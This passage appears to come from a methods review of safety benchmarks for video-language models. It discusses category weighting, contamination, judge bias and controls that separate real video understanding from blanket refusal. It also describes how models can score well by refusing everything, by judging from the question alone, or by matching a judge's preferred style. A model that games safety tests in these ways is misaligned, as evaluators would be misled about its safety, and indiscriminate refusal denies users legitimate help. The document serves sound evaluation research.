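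Anyone with a list of the test videos could check how typical they are by computing each video's similarity to the average for its scene, doing the same for a random sample of uploads showing that scene, and comparing the two sets of values. Until someone does, it is safer to read SafeVidBench as a test on fairly typical videos.

A developer building a new test can avoid the uncertainty by sorting each scene's candidate videos by similarity to the average and drawing equal numbers from the nearest, middle and farthest thirds. This is a form of stratified sampling, which Bean and colleagues recommend along with random sampling. Reporting a separate safety rate for each third would show whether the model becomes less safe as the footage becomes less typical. Someone has to check the farthest third by hand, though, because it will also contain the wrongly labelled videos.

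### Choosing the weights

Most benchmarks report one number, and the weights behind it can decide which of two models looks safer. In this invented example, model A is better on the common harms and model B is better on the rare, severe one:

| Harm category | Model A's safety rate | Model B's safety rate | Share of harmful requests in real use | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 98% | 88% | 70% | 1 |
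| Dangerous stunts | 90% | 86% | 28% | 3 |
| Weapons | 70% | 96% | 2% | 16 |

The same answers give four different comparisons:

| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 86.0% | 90.0% | B |
| By real use | 95.2% | 87.6% | A |
| By severity | 74.4% | 94.1% | B |
| By real use times severity | 89.6% | 88.5% | A |

Equal weights suit a developer who doesn't yet know how people will use the model. Weighting categories by real use gives an estimate of how often a harmful request will get a safe answer, but the weapons category makes up only 2% of that score, so a model could fail every weapons question and still score well. Weighting by severity protects against that, but gives almost no weight to the privacy failures that users would meet most often.

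Multiplying use by severity is the standard approach in risk engineering because it estimates total harm. But it makes the ranking depend on a severity ratio that is hard to defend. Here, model A ranks higher if a weapons failure is 16 times as bad as a privacy failure, and model B ranks higher if it is 25 times as bad. The two models tie at about 20, and very few people could say with confidence whether the right figure is higher or lower.

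Published severity scales offer limited help. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels. For a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, they took four levels of urgency from a clinical assessment and asked experts to convert them to weights. The experts chose 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Equally spaced weights would have been 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, giving the milder cases much more weight.

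Data on real use can change the results just as much. For each category, Yu and colleagues took the share of benchmark requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an older text model, failed to refuse, and multiplied it by that category's share of messages in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their printed results don't match their formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their inputs.

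| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Unrefused requests per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but the estimated numbers of unrefused requests differ by a factor of about 800. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones, which is doubtful. An unrefused request also doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. People who upload videos will ask about different things from people who type, so the developer of a video model would need its own usage records.

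Benchmarks that don't choose weights still have them. Wang and colleagues count every question in SafeVidBench equally and group the subcategories into seven broader harm categories, so a category has more influence if they divided it more finely. Most models' published percentages fit 360 questions about discrimination and 60 about extreme threats. A failure rate on discrimination thus counts six times as much as the same failure rate on extreme threats. (The seven groups add up to 1,440 questions, 60 more than the test contains, so one subcategory probably appears in two groups.)

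The ranking of two models on the Base questions depends on how much weight extreme threats are given. Before Wang and colleagues gave it any safety training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.0%, effectively a tie with Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking at 76.9%. If the seven categories are weighted equally, Gemini leads by four points, with 78.8% to Qwen's 74.8%. That lead comes entirely from the 60 questions on extreme threats, where Gemini answered 97% safely and Qwen 45%. Without that category, Qwen leads by 79.7% to 75.8%.

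The choice of weights would matter less if models that were safe in one category were always safe in the others, because any weights would then give much the same ranking. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on text models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used the results of 81 models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to test whether a single underlying tendency to refuse could explain which items each model passed.

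Statistical models were fitted to part of the results and used to predict the rest. Their error was measured by log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to what happened. The best model with a single tendency had a log-loss of 0.322. Allowing separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reduced this to 0.258. Dividing the items into seven harm topics instead gave almost the same result, 0.255.

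The tendencies were related but not interchangeable. Direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785, while copyright had correlations of only 0.451 and 0.603 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and less on whether the model recognises a harmful request. A video benchmark could easily mix causes in the same way. For example, a model that can't read small print would pass many privacy questions because it can't read the text on a badge.

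Averaging can create apparent differences between developers' models. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse, the two groups still performed differently on 13 items. When they matched the models separately within each of the three kinds of request, only one item still showed a difference. They warn that matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences, so this doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike. Many of the 81 models are also closely related, and two language models did the judging.

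The evidence comes from text, but it is enough to make a single safety rate a poor basis for choosing between models. The developer should publish the safety rate and number of questions for every category, so that readers can apply their own weights. If a headline score is needed, the developer should fix its weights before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to pick weights that favour the new model.

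### Harms that the training barely covers

How a test distributes its questions among harms matters even more when the training data is uneven. Kumar and colleagues compared the harm categories of training and test prompts for text models they had trained with DPO, each on about 7,400 cleaned preference pairs. They used GPT-4o-mini to assign a category to every training prompt and every prompt in three outside benchmarks, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 38.6% of the test prompts.

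| Harm categories | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful answers after standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% |
| Each 5% or more of training | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% |

The models gave harmful answers almost twice as often in the thinly covered categories. A test with the same mix of harms as the training data would have largely missed this. Weighted by the mix in the three benchmarks, the published category rates average 20.2% harmful answers, after excluding prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as unclear or not harmful. The average would be 15.4% with the training data's mix and 22.3% with equal weights for the 11 categories.

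Thin coverage is a likely cause of the gap but not the only possible one. Even careful models often answer prompts about political campaigning and unqualified professional advice, two of the thinly covered categories. Removing both lowers the harmful answer rate for the thinly covered group only to 26.7%, so they explain a small part of the gap. Some individual categories also don't fit the pattern. Prompts about child sexual abuse made up 0.9% of the training data, yet the models gave no harmful answers to the test prompts on that subject. Illegal activity made up 26.1% of the training data and still had a harmful answer rate of 21.6%.

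Results for each category before training are missing. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose built-in safety training had been removed, and these gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The categories could therefore have differed somewhat from the start, though probably not enough to account for all of the gap.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a different training method, which presents the preference pairs in order of difficulty and periodically updates the frozen copy of the model. It reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. They stress that the reduction in percentage points was larger where coverage was thin, but the relative reductions were nearly equal, at 75% and 73%. The method seems to have helped both groups about equally, and harmful answers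 remained more common in the thinly covered categories.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the prompts differed in ways that category counts can't show. They turned every prompt into a vector with a sentence encoder and trained a simple classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts, then scored it on prompts it had not seen. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

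| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the training data | 0.503 |
| Training data and HEx-PHI | 0.964 |
| Training data and SORRY-Bench | 0.978 |
| Training data and AdvBench | 0.998 |

The three benchmarks clearly differ from the training data, but the AUC doesn't show how. Xie and colleagues note that every harmful prompt in AdvBench is a command, and they deliberately wrote their own basic prompts as commands too. The two datasets that supplied the training prompts also contain ordinary questions, such as one from someone who wants to hide a licence plate and take free petrol. If many such questions remained after the cleaning, the classifier could separate many prompts by grammar alone, even if the harms were the same.

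To check how much of the difference is style, a developer can have a language model rewrite all the prompts in one grammatical form and then repeat the test. If the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.60, most of the original difference was style. For a video benchmark, it makes sense to run the test separately on vectors of the questions and on vectors of the video frames. An AUC of 0.95 for the questions and 0.52 for the videos would mean that the benchmark's questions differ from those in the training data, but its footage is very similar.

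## Checking that the score depends on the video and not on blanket refusal

Even when the test videos are new and spread evenly over scenes and harms, a model can score well without using them. It can refuse every question, or decide from the question alone, refusing when the words suggest harm and answering otherwise. Removing overlap with the training data doesn't prevent either shortcut, because neither relies on having seen the test items before.

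Blanket refusal is easy to expose if the test includes harmless questions. Here are two invented models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless items:

| | Harmful items: safe answer | Harmful items: unsafe answer | Harmless items: refused | Harmless items: answered | Safety rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Careful model | 184 | 16 | 10 | 190 | 92% | 5% |

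On safety rate alone, the useless model wins. Subtracting over-refusal from the safety rate gives it 0 points and the careful model 87.

SafeVidBench contains only harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues report only a safety rate for it, though they also report a helpfulness rate for three of their five outside benchmarks. Their training data makes flat refusals less likely because they told GPT-4 to avoid simple refusals and offer safer alternatives, but a model could still learn to be cautious about everything. If someone asks what colour a woman's coat is and gets a paragraph about privacy, the judge should count that as over-refusal even though the model didn't explicitly refuse.

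### Five versions of one item

A model that reads only the question can pass the test above if all the harmful questions sound harmful and the harmless ones don't. To catch it, the developer changes one part of an item at a time. For the cash machine clip, the steps are:

1. Run the original item, with the harmless-looking question "Which keys does she press?"
2. Remove the video and ask the same question.
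3. Attach a different video, drawn at random from the test, such as a walk through a forest.
4. Go back to the original video and ask a harmless question, such as "What colour is her coat?"
5. Ask the original question about a video that makes it harmless, such as a woman playing the piano.

Four kinds of model would respond as follows:

| Version | Refuses everything | Decides from the question | Decides from the video | Combines the two |
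|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Declines | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| No video | Declines | Declines | Asks for the video | Asks for the video |
| Forest video | Declines | Declines | Says there are no keys | Says there are no keys |
| Coat question | Declines | Answers | Declines | Answers |
| Piano video | Declines | Declines | Answers | Answers |

The original item can't separate the four. The no-video run is the easiest control because it needs no new material. If removing the video barely changes the safety rate, a model can pass the test without watching anything. The model may still be right to refuse, since "Tell me her PIN so that I can use her card" deserves a refusal whatever the video shows. Such questions belong in a safety test, but they need a separate score because they barely test whether the model understands the video.

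Without the video, the model may also refuse because it has nothing to look at. The forest video avoids this problem because the model still receives frames. However, the question no longer makes sense, so this version shows only whether the model's response changes, not whether the model can tell harmful from harmless.

The coat question and the piano video are harmless twins of the original item, and both have a clear right answer. A model that refuses whenever the video shows a cash machine fails the coat question but passes the piano video. A model that refuses whenever the question contains "keys" does the reverse, so the test needs both twins. The twins must also stay on the same side of the split as the original.

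A useful score is the share of pairs in which the model answers the original safely and also answers the twin. If *s* is the safety rate on the originals and *o* is over-refusal on the twins, this share, *a*, lies within

$$
s - o \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min(s,\, 1 - o)
$$

For example, a model with a safety rate of 92% and over-refusal of 13% handles between 79% and 87% of the pairs correctly. A model that ignores the video and is safe only when it refuses will fail every piano-type pair if it always responds in the same way to the same question. If it refuses at random with probability *r*, it passes *r*(1 − *r*) of them, which is at most 25%. The judge should also check that the answer to the twin is correct, because a vague reply such as "She presses several keys" is harmless for both videos.

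Running the controls before and after training shows what the training changed. Suppose that training raises a model's refusal rate on harmless-looking questions from 40% to 90% when they are paired with the original videos, and from 5% to 55% when they are paired with harmless ones. Refusals rose by 50 points in both cases, so the training made the model more likely to refuse the questions without making it better at telling the videos apart.

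A harmless video and a harmless question can also be harmful together. A clip of a family loading suitcases into a car is innocent, and so is the question "When will they be back?", but together they could help a burglar. A full set of controls therefore pairs both harmful and harmless videos with both harmful and harmless questions, and includes these harmful combinations of harmless parts. Existing tests cover only some of these cases. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, asked both of their question types with a harmful video and with no video, but not with a harmless video.

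### When the question gives the harm away

Research on still images shows how much a test can miss when its questions reveal the harm. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated why safety training on text alone seemed to work as well as training on images and text together. They suspected that the questions in existing benchmarks described the danger in the picture, so a model could refuse without using the image.

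Hu and colleagues count a question as revealing the harm if a safety judge labels it unsafe both with the image and without it. They ran this check on every item in four benchmarks, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge. In VLSafe, the classifier labelled 91.35% of items unsafe with the image and 91.08% unsafe both with and without it. The two percentages differed by less than one percentage point in all four benchmarks.

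A classifier that makes little use of images would also produce almost no difference, which weakens this result. On HarmBench's image set, another of the four, the classifier labelled only 30.91% of the items unsafe even with the image, so it may have missed harms that only the picture showed. A developer who copies the check for video should use a second judge, as Hu and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and have people read a sample of the items that neither judge flags.

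VLSBench is designed so that its questions don't reveal the harm shown in the images. Models wrote harmful questions about images, and GPT-4o rewrote each question to remove the wording that revealed the harm. GPT-4o then discarded rewrites that still revealed it or had lost the original meaning. A final check removed mismatched and harmless pairs, leaving 2,241 items. In one, the image shows drugs and syringes, while the question mentions only getting fast results with "this equipment".

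The table compares safety rates on two older benchmarks and on VLSBench. All the training shown is supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety training | SafeBench (%) | VLSafe (%) | VLSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None added | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Text only | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Images and text | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
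| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text only | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Images and text | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.4 |

After training on text alone, LLaVA appeared almost perfectly safe on the older benchmarks but gave unsafe answers to 86% of the items in VLSBench. Hu and colleagues used different judges for the old and new benchmarks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

Qwen2-VL-7B's result is harder to explain. Text-only training raised its VLSBench score by 53.6 points, about 83% of the gain from training on images and text. Perhaps the model could already detect the danger in the pictures and learned from the text how to respond. But it may simply have become more cautious, since 55.7 of its 67.4 points came from answers with a warning and only 11.7 from refusals. VLSBench contains only harmful pairs, so distinguishing between these explanations would require matching harmless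 pairs.

Hu and colleagues also removed the images from 200 VLSBench items. Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16% to 29.5%, and its refusal rate rose from 1% to 19.5%. This control is hard to interpret. The questions look harmless, so some of the extra refusals probably happened only because the model had no picture to work from. The judge needs a separate label for replies that ask for the missing video, or they will be counted as safe behaviour.

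### What the VideoSafetyEval scores rule out

Most of the harmful questions in VideoSafetyEval are recognisably harmful without the video. In the March 2026 version of their study, Sun and colleagues tested 21 models on the 3,800 harmful questions about harmful videos, both with and without the video. Every model was safer without it, by 23 points on average. GPT-4o's safety rate rose from 73.0% to 98.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 86.7% to 99.5%. A model that learns to judge the question alone can therefore score close to 100%.

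That affects how to read the gain from VideoSafety-R1, the training method that Sun and colleagues propose. The training raised VideoLLaMA3-2B's safety rate with the video from 18.4% to 89.5%, about the same as the 89.3% it scored on the text alone before this training. (The first version of the paper gives the gain as 65.1 points, but the March 2026 version corrects it to 71.1.) The model may have learned to recognise harmful footage, or the training may only have restored the caution it already showed when given only the text.

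The score on harmful questions about harmless videos rose even more, from 21.5% to 97.6%. That rise is consistent with either explanation, because an openly harmful question calls for a safe answer whatever the video shows. The training does encourage the model to use the video, since part of the reward depends on labelling the video and the question separately as harmful or harmless. Testing the trained model on harmless-looking questions, each asked about a harmful video and a closely matched harmless one, would show how much it learned to do so.

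Blanket refusal is easier to rule out because VideoSafetyEval also has 3,800 harmless questions. These results are for different defences on one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SPA-VL, VLGuard and MM-RLHF are training methods developed for still images, and Self-Reminder involves no training.

| Defence | Safety rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 2.8 | 54.5 |
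| Self-Reminder | 65.2 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| MM-RLHF | 72.5 | 6.6 | 65.9 |
| SPA-VL | 86.9 | 0.0 | 86.9 |
| VideoSafety-R1 | 95.4 | 1.0 | 94.4 |
| VLGuard | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

The model trained on VLGuard is the only one with a perfect safety rate, but it also refused almost every harmless question. A possible cause is the wording pattern that Chen and colleagues found in VLGuard. A model that recognises harmless questions by the opening they usually have in VLGuard would refuse nearly all harmless questions that begin differently.

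VideoSafety-R1's high score on Qwen clearly doesn't come from refusing everything. The model could still be using only the question, because the harmless items are ordinary questions that don't share their wording with the harmful ones. Similarly, SPA-VL's 86.9% could mean that safety learned from still images carries over to video, or that the questions contain enough evidence for the model to respond safely without using the video.

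VideoSafety-R1 raised over-refusal more on VideoLLaMA3-2B, from 0.7% to 13.4%, or from about 27 refused questions to 509. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because the untrained model refused 15.7% of the harmless questions when it had no video. That standard is too lenient, because the trained model did have the video. The harmless questions come with both harmful and harmless videos, so separate over-refusal rates for the two would show whether the trained model refuses more only when the video is harmful or also when it is harmless.

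Comparing harmful and harmless footage gives a rough idea of how much the content of the video matters before training:

| Model | Harmful question, harmful video (%) | Harmful question, harmless video (%) | Harmful question, no video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 18.4 | 21.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 72.1 |

The content matters more for Qwen, where the difference between harmful and harmless footage is 9.4 points, nearly two thirds of the difference between harmful footage and no footage. But the harmless videos came with a separate set of questions, so a few points could reflect differences in difficulty. Using the same questions for both kinds of video would remove that doubt.

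### Harms that take time to see

The controls for still images also work for video when one frame is enough to show the harm, as with a gun on a table. But some harms depend on what changes from one frame to the next, and a model could pass all five versions of the cash machine item while treating each frame as a separate photograph.

Both video benchmarks include a comparison with fewer frames. Sun and colleagues gave four models either nine frames in sequence, nine frames tiled into a single image, or only the middle frame. The figures are safety rates:

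| Model | Nine frames in sequence (%) | Nine frames in one image (%) | Middle frame only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.6 | 64.9 | 73.5 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 33.4 | 43.8 | 55.6 |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 23.2 | 28.8 | 35.1 |

All four models were safest when given the least visual input. The amount of input does not seem to be the main reason, because when Sun and colleagues turned harmful photographs into motionless videos, varying the length from 1 to 60 frames hardly changed the safety rate. They conclude that models are less safe with full videos because the harmful content is richer. That may be right, but if the accompanying text already conveys the harm, a model doesn't need to follow the action to answer safely. The comparison therefore shows that video can make a model less likely to refuse, but not whether the models can recognise a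 harm that develops over time.

Liu and colleagues' harmless-looking questions are more informative, because there the harm comes mainly from the video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave unsafe answers to 66.9% of these questions when given one frame and 77.2% when given 64, which suggests that most of the harms were visible in a single frame. The production method also supports this interpretation, since Liu and colleagues made the clips by generating a still image of the subject and then animating it. Controls designed for still images are therefore mostly sufficient for a test like this.

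A developer who wants to test harms that unfold over time should find out which items contain them. One way is to show annotators each clip's frames separately, then shuffled, then in order, with different annotators for each version. If annotators can recognise the harm from any single frame, the item is effectively an image test. Checking only the middle frame isn't enough, because a gun, for example, may be visible only at the end. If annotators need several frames but the order doesn't matter, the item tests whether the model can combine evidence. An item tests the sequence of events only if annotators can judge it correctly when the frames are in order but not when they are shuffled.

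If the right response to an item depends on the order of events, the item needs a twin that differs only in that order. Suppose a clip shows a woman taking a wallet out of a stranger's bag in a café, and the question is "How does she do it without him noticing?" Played backwards, the clip shows her slipping a wallet into the bag, and explaining how she does that is much less likely to help a thief. The room, the people and the individual frames are the same, so a model that ignores order will respond to both versions in the same way. Reversed footage can look unnatural, especially if someone walks past in the background, so it is better to film both actions where possible.

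Another option is to trim the clip so that it ends before the woman reaches for the bag. A harmless question such as "What is she drinking?" then tests whether the model has learned to refuse questions about any café scene. Asking the same question about the full clip shows whether the theft makes the model refuse even a harmless question.

None of these controls is a fair test if the model never receives the important frames. With eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute clip, a two-second theft has about a 27% chance of appearing in any of them. The developer should inspect the sampled frames before attributing a failure to the safety training. If the frames miss the event, the developer should either sample more densely or record that the model could not see it.

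## Finding overlap that the split does not remove

Even a perfect split between the training and test sets leaves other kinds of overlap, which comparing the two sets does not reveal. A model may already have seen the test videos in pretraining. The same language model may have written the questions for both sets, and the model that judges the results may be closely related to the one that wrote the training answers. After the benchmark is published, developers may also train later models on the test set.

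### Videos the model saw in pretraining

The SafeVid-350K videos come from InternVid-10M-FLT, a public subset of 10 million clips from InternVid. The full collection has 234 million clips cut from more than 7 million web videos. *PVC* (2024) and *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions* (2026) both describe models pretrained on this subset. The SafeVidBench videos probably come from the subset too, though Wang and colleagues don't state the source. If so, such a model could have been pretrained on most of the test videos before its safety training began.

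Neither of those models appears in the SafeVidBench results, but two model families that do appear have a weaker link to InternVid through another dataset. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Video*, built that dataset from 178,510 videos selected from ten public sources, including InternVid-10M. *InternVideo2.5* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the LLaVA-Video dataset in its list of training data, although the list doesn't name InternVid itself. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that InternVL2.5 was also fine-tuned on the LLaVA-Video dataset.

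This indirect route probably exposed few of the test videos. Even if all 178,510 videos came from InternVid's 7 million, a test video chosen independently would have about a 2.5% chance of being among them. The chance would be higher if the 10 million clips came from far fewer than 7 million videos, or if both teams favoured the same kinds of upload. Comparing YouTube IDs would give an exact count of the shared videos.

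Wang and colleagues trained two models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-NeXT-Video came out in April 2024, several months before the LLaVA-Video dataset, so it can't have received InternVid footage through that dataset. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came out later and could have, but its release date isn't evidence that it did. Either model's developers could also have used InternVid directly.

A model gains much less from having seen a video than from having seen a safe answer about it. In pretraining, the cash machine clip might come with the caption "a woman withdraws money". The caption may help the model recognise the scene, but the model can't learn from it that reading out her PIN is wrong. Ordinary question-and-answer data could even make the model less safe, because training on it rewards direct answers about whatever is on the screen.

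Familiar footage can raise the score both before and after safety training, so it inflates the measured gain only if the training works better on videos the model saw in pretraining. To check this, the developer can divide the test videos by whether their IDs appear in known pretraining sets. If the safety rate rises from 72% to 96% on the familiar videos and from 70% to 89% on the others, the gains are 24 and 19 points, and familiarity could explain the five-point difference.

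If a model's training data is secret, the evaluator can look for signs of memorisation. In one test, the evaluator gives the model InternVid clips, each with the first half of its original caption, and counts how often the model completes the caption word for word. The evaluator then compares this rate with the rate on clips from after the model's release, captioned by the same program, because the model can't have seen those captions. A negative result is only weak evidence that the training data didn't include the clips, since a model can learn to recognise a scene without memorising its caption.

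### One question writer for both sets

Gemini 2.0 Pro probably generated the questions for SafeVidBench-Base as well as those for SafeVid-350K. If a model trained on SafeVid-350K learns to respond cautiously to Gemini's common phrases, it will look safer on SafeVidBench-Base than it would with questions from real users.

Gaps in what Gemini's questions cover are harder to notice than its phrasing. For the training set, Gemini worked only from text based on descriptions by LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, so it could not write a question about a detail that all three had missed, such as a house number reflected in a car window. The test would have the same gaps if its descriptions were made in the same way. Wang and colleagues later trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video and a version of Qwen2.5-VL, so the test may leave out the details that these models are most likely to miss. They acknowledge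 that their method depends on how faithful the descriptions are.

The SafeVidBench results are weak evidence that a model's safety rate depends on who wrote the questions. When people rewrote the Base questions for SafeVidBench-Challenge, the safety rates of the three Gemini models fell by 14 to 18 points, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rose by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Gemini models may be more cautious when a question is in Gemini's own style. But the safety rate of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has no known connection to Gemini, also fell by 17 points.

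A better check is to have a second writer watch the held-out videos and write questions for the same combinations of scene and harm. Running the model on both writers' questions before safety training shows whether one set is harder. If the sets are equally hard but the model does worse on the second writer's questions after training, it has probably learned some of the first writer's habits.

Two writers also make it possible to estimate how many harmful requests both of them missed. Suppose each writer lists the harmful requests that a group of videos invites. Writer A finds *n*<sub>A</sub> requests, writer B finds *n*<sub>B</sub>, and *m* appear on both lists. If they worked independently, the estimated total is

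$$
N = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}
$$

If writer A lists 60 requests, writer B lists 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. B found half of A's requests, so B's 50 are probably about half of the total. The two lists together contain 80 different requests, which leaves about 20 that neither writer thought of. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

The estimate is too low if the writers tend to think of the same things, as two language models trained on similar text probably will. A person is therefore a better second writer than another language model, at least for finding blind spots.

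### Judges that prefer familiar answers

GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in SafeVid-350K, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, judged the results. GPT-4o may favour a model that has learned to write like GPT-4, even if that model's answers are no safer. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this kind of bias preference leakage and measure it in text models.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The same three large models then compared these copies, the students, in pairs and judged which gave the better answers to general questions.

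If *W*<sub>own</sub> is a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and *W*<sub>other</sub> is its win rate when its rival's teacher is the judge, the leakage score simplifies to

$$
\frac{W_{\text{own}} - W_{\text{other}}}{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}
$$

averaged over the two students. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score on two benchmarks was 23.6%. If the bias were equal on both sides, each student would win about 62% of the comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did.

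The effect was large in both pairings that involved Gemini, with scores between 16.4% and 27.9%, but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, whose students scored −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences as judges, in which case replacing one with the other would not remove much bias.

Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

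| Relationship between answer writer and judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| The answer writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

SafeVid's combination of GPT-4 and GPT-4o is closest to the third row. SafeVid also used DPO, which had a leakage score of 5.2% in a separate experiment, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning. But the large models in that experiment only chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 wrote SafeVid's preferred answers, so training on them could pass on more of GPT-4's style than the 5.2% suggests.

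These percentages cannot be subtracted from a safety rate, because they come from comparisons between two answers to general questions, while a safety judge labels one answer at a time. Li and colleagues found less leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Many safety verdicts are just as clear, but the judge's preferences can affect its verdict on a long, polite answer that gives away part of a dangerous method.

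Judge bias is unlikely to explain all of SafeVid's improvement. Safety training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Base by 18.8 points, or 260 answers. If the training had achieved nothing, GPT-4o would have to be wrong about one in five of the answers it called safe, roughly. Close rankings are much less reliable. A slight preference for GPT-4's style could produce the 12-answer difference on Challenge between the trained Qwen (89.8%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.9%).

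Asking the judge whether an answer came from a related model doesn't help, because the judges that Li and colleagues tested were about as accurate as guessing at recognising their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing among three equally common students. This shows that the students have distinct styles, but not that the judge rewards those styles.

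People can measure the bias directly by labelling a sample of answers from before and after training without knowing which are which. Suppose GPT-4o judges 77% of the answers safe before training and 96% after, while people judge 76% safe before and 91% after. GPT-4o then overstates the 15-point improvement by four points. Both sets of answers need human labels because a judge that is equally lenient with both may still measure the improvement correctly.

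Rewriting the answers in a neutral style before judging is a less reliable solution. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. In another, which compared a judge's verdicts with human ones, the bias was slightly higher with paraphrasing (18.7 points) than without it (17.8). Calibrating the judge with a separate set of examples worked better there, reducing the bias to 7.3 points. A rewrite can also change the safety of an answer by dropping a warning or a dangerous detail, so someone would have to check the rewrites.

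### When the test becomes public

Once a test is published, developers may train later models on its items, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web by accident. SafeVidBench has a further problem because its training set, SafeVid-350K, is also public. Training a new model on SafeVid-350K prepares it for the scenes and harms in the test, and probably for the question writer's style. Comparing that model's score with the score of a model that never used SafeVid-350K would be misleading, even if neither had seen a test item.

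Wang and colleagues recognise that models may have trained on some of the older benchmarks they use, so they report helpfulness alongside safety on those. A model that has only memorised refusals should be safe but unhelpful. GPT-4o shows this pattern on StrongReject, a set of text jailbreaks, where it scored 100% for safety and 1.3% for helpfulness. But a model that refuses briefly whenever it sees a jailbreak would get similar scores without having memorised anything. The check also wouldn't detect memorisation if the memorised answers were both safe and helpful.

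Comparing published items with new ones is more direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) does this for ten guardrail models, which label requests as harmful or harmless before a chatbot answers them. The test had 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The first three columns of figures in the table are Young's. The last is an estimate of the drop that would occur just because the two sets of prompts have different mixes of harmful and harmless requests.

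| Guardrail model | Accuracy on public prompts (%) | Accuracy on new prompts (%) | Drop (points) | Drop expected from the mix alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | About 0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | About 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | About 24 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | About 5 |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts affects accuracy, and about 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B classifies nearly every prompt as safe, so it does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones. Its accuracy would have fallen by about 24 points even if it had detected the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. This estimate uses each model's overall accuracy on harmless prompts, and the same calculation explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop.

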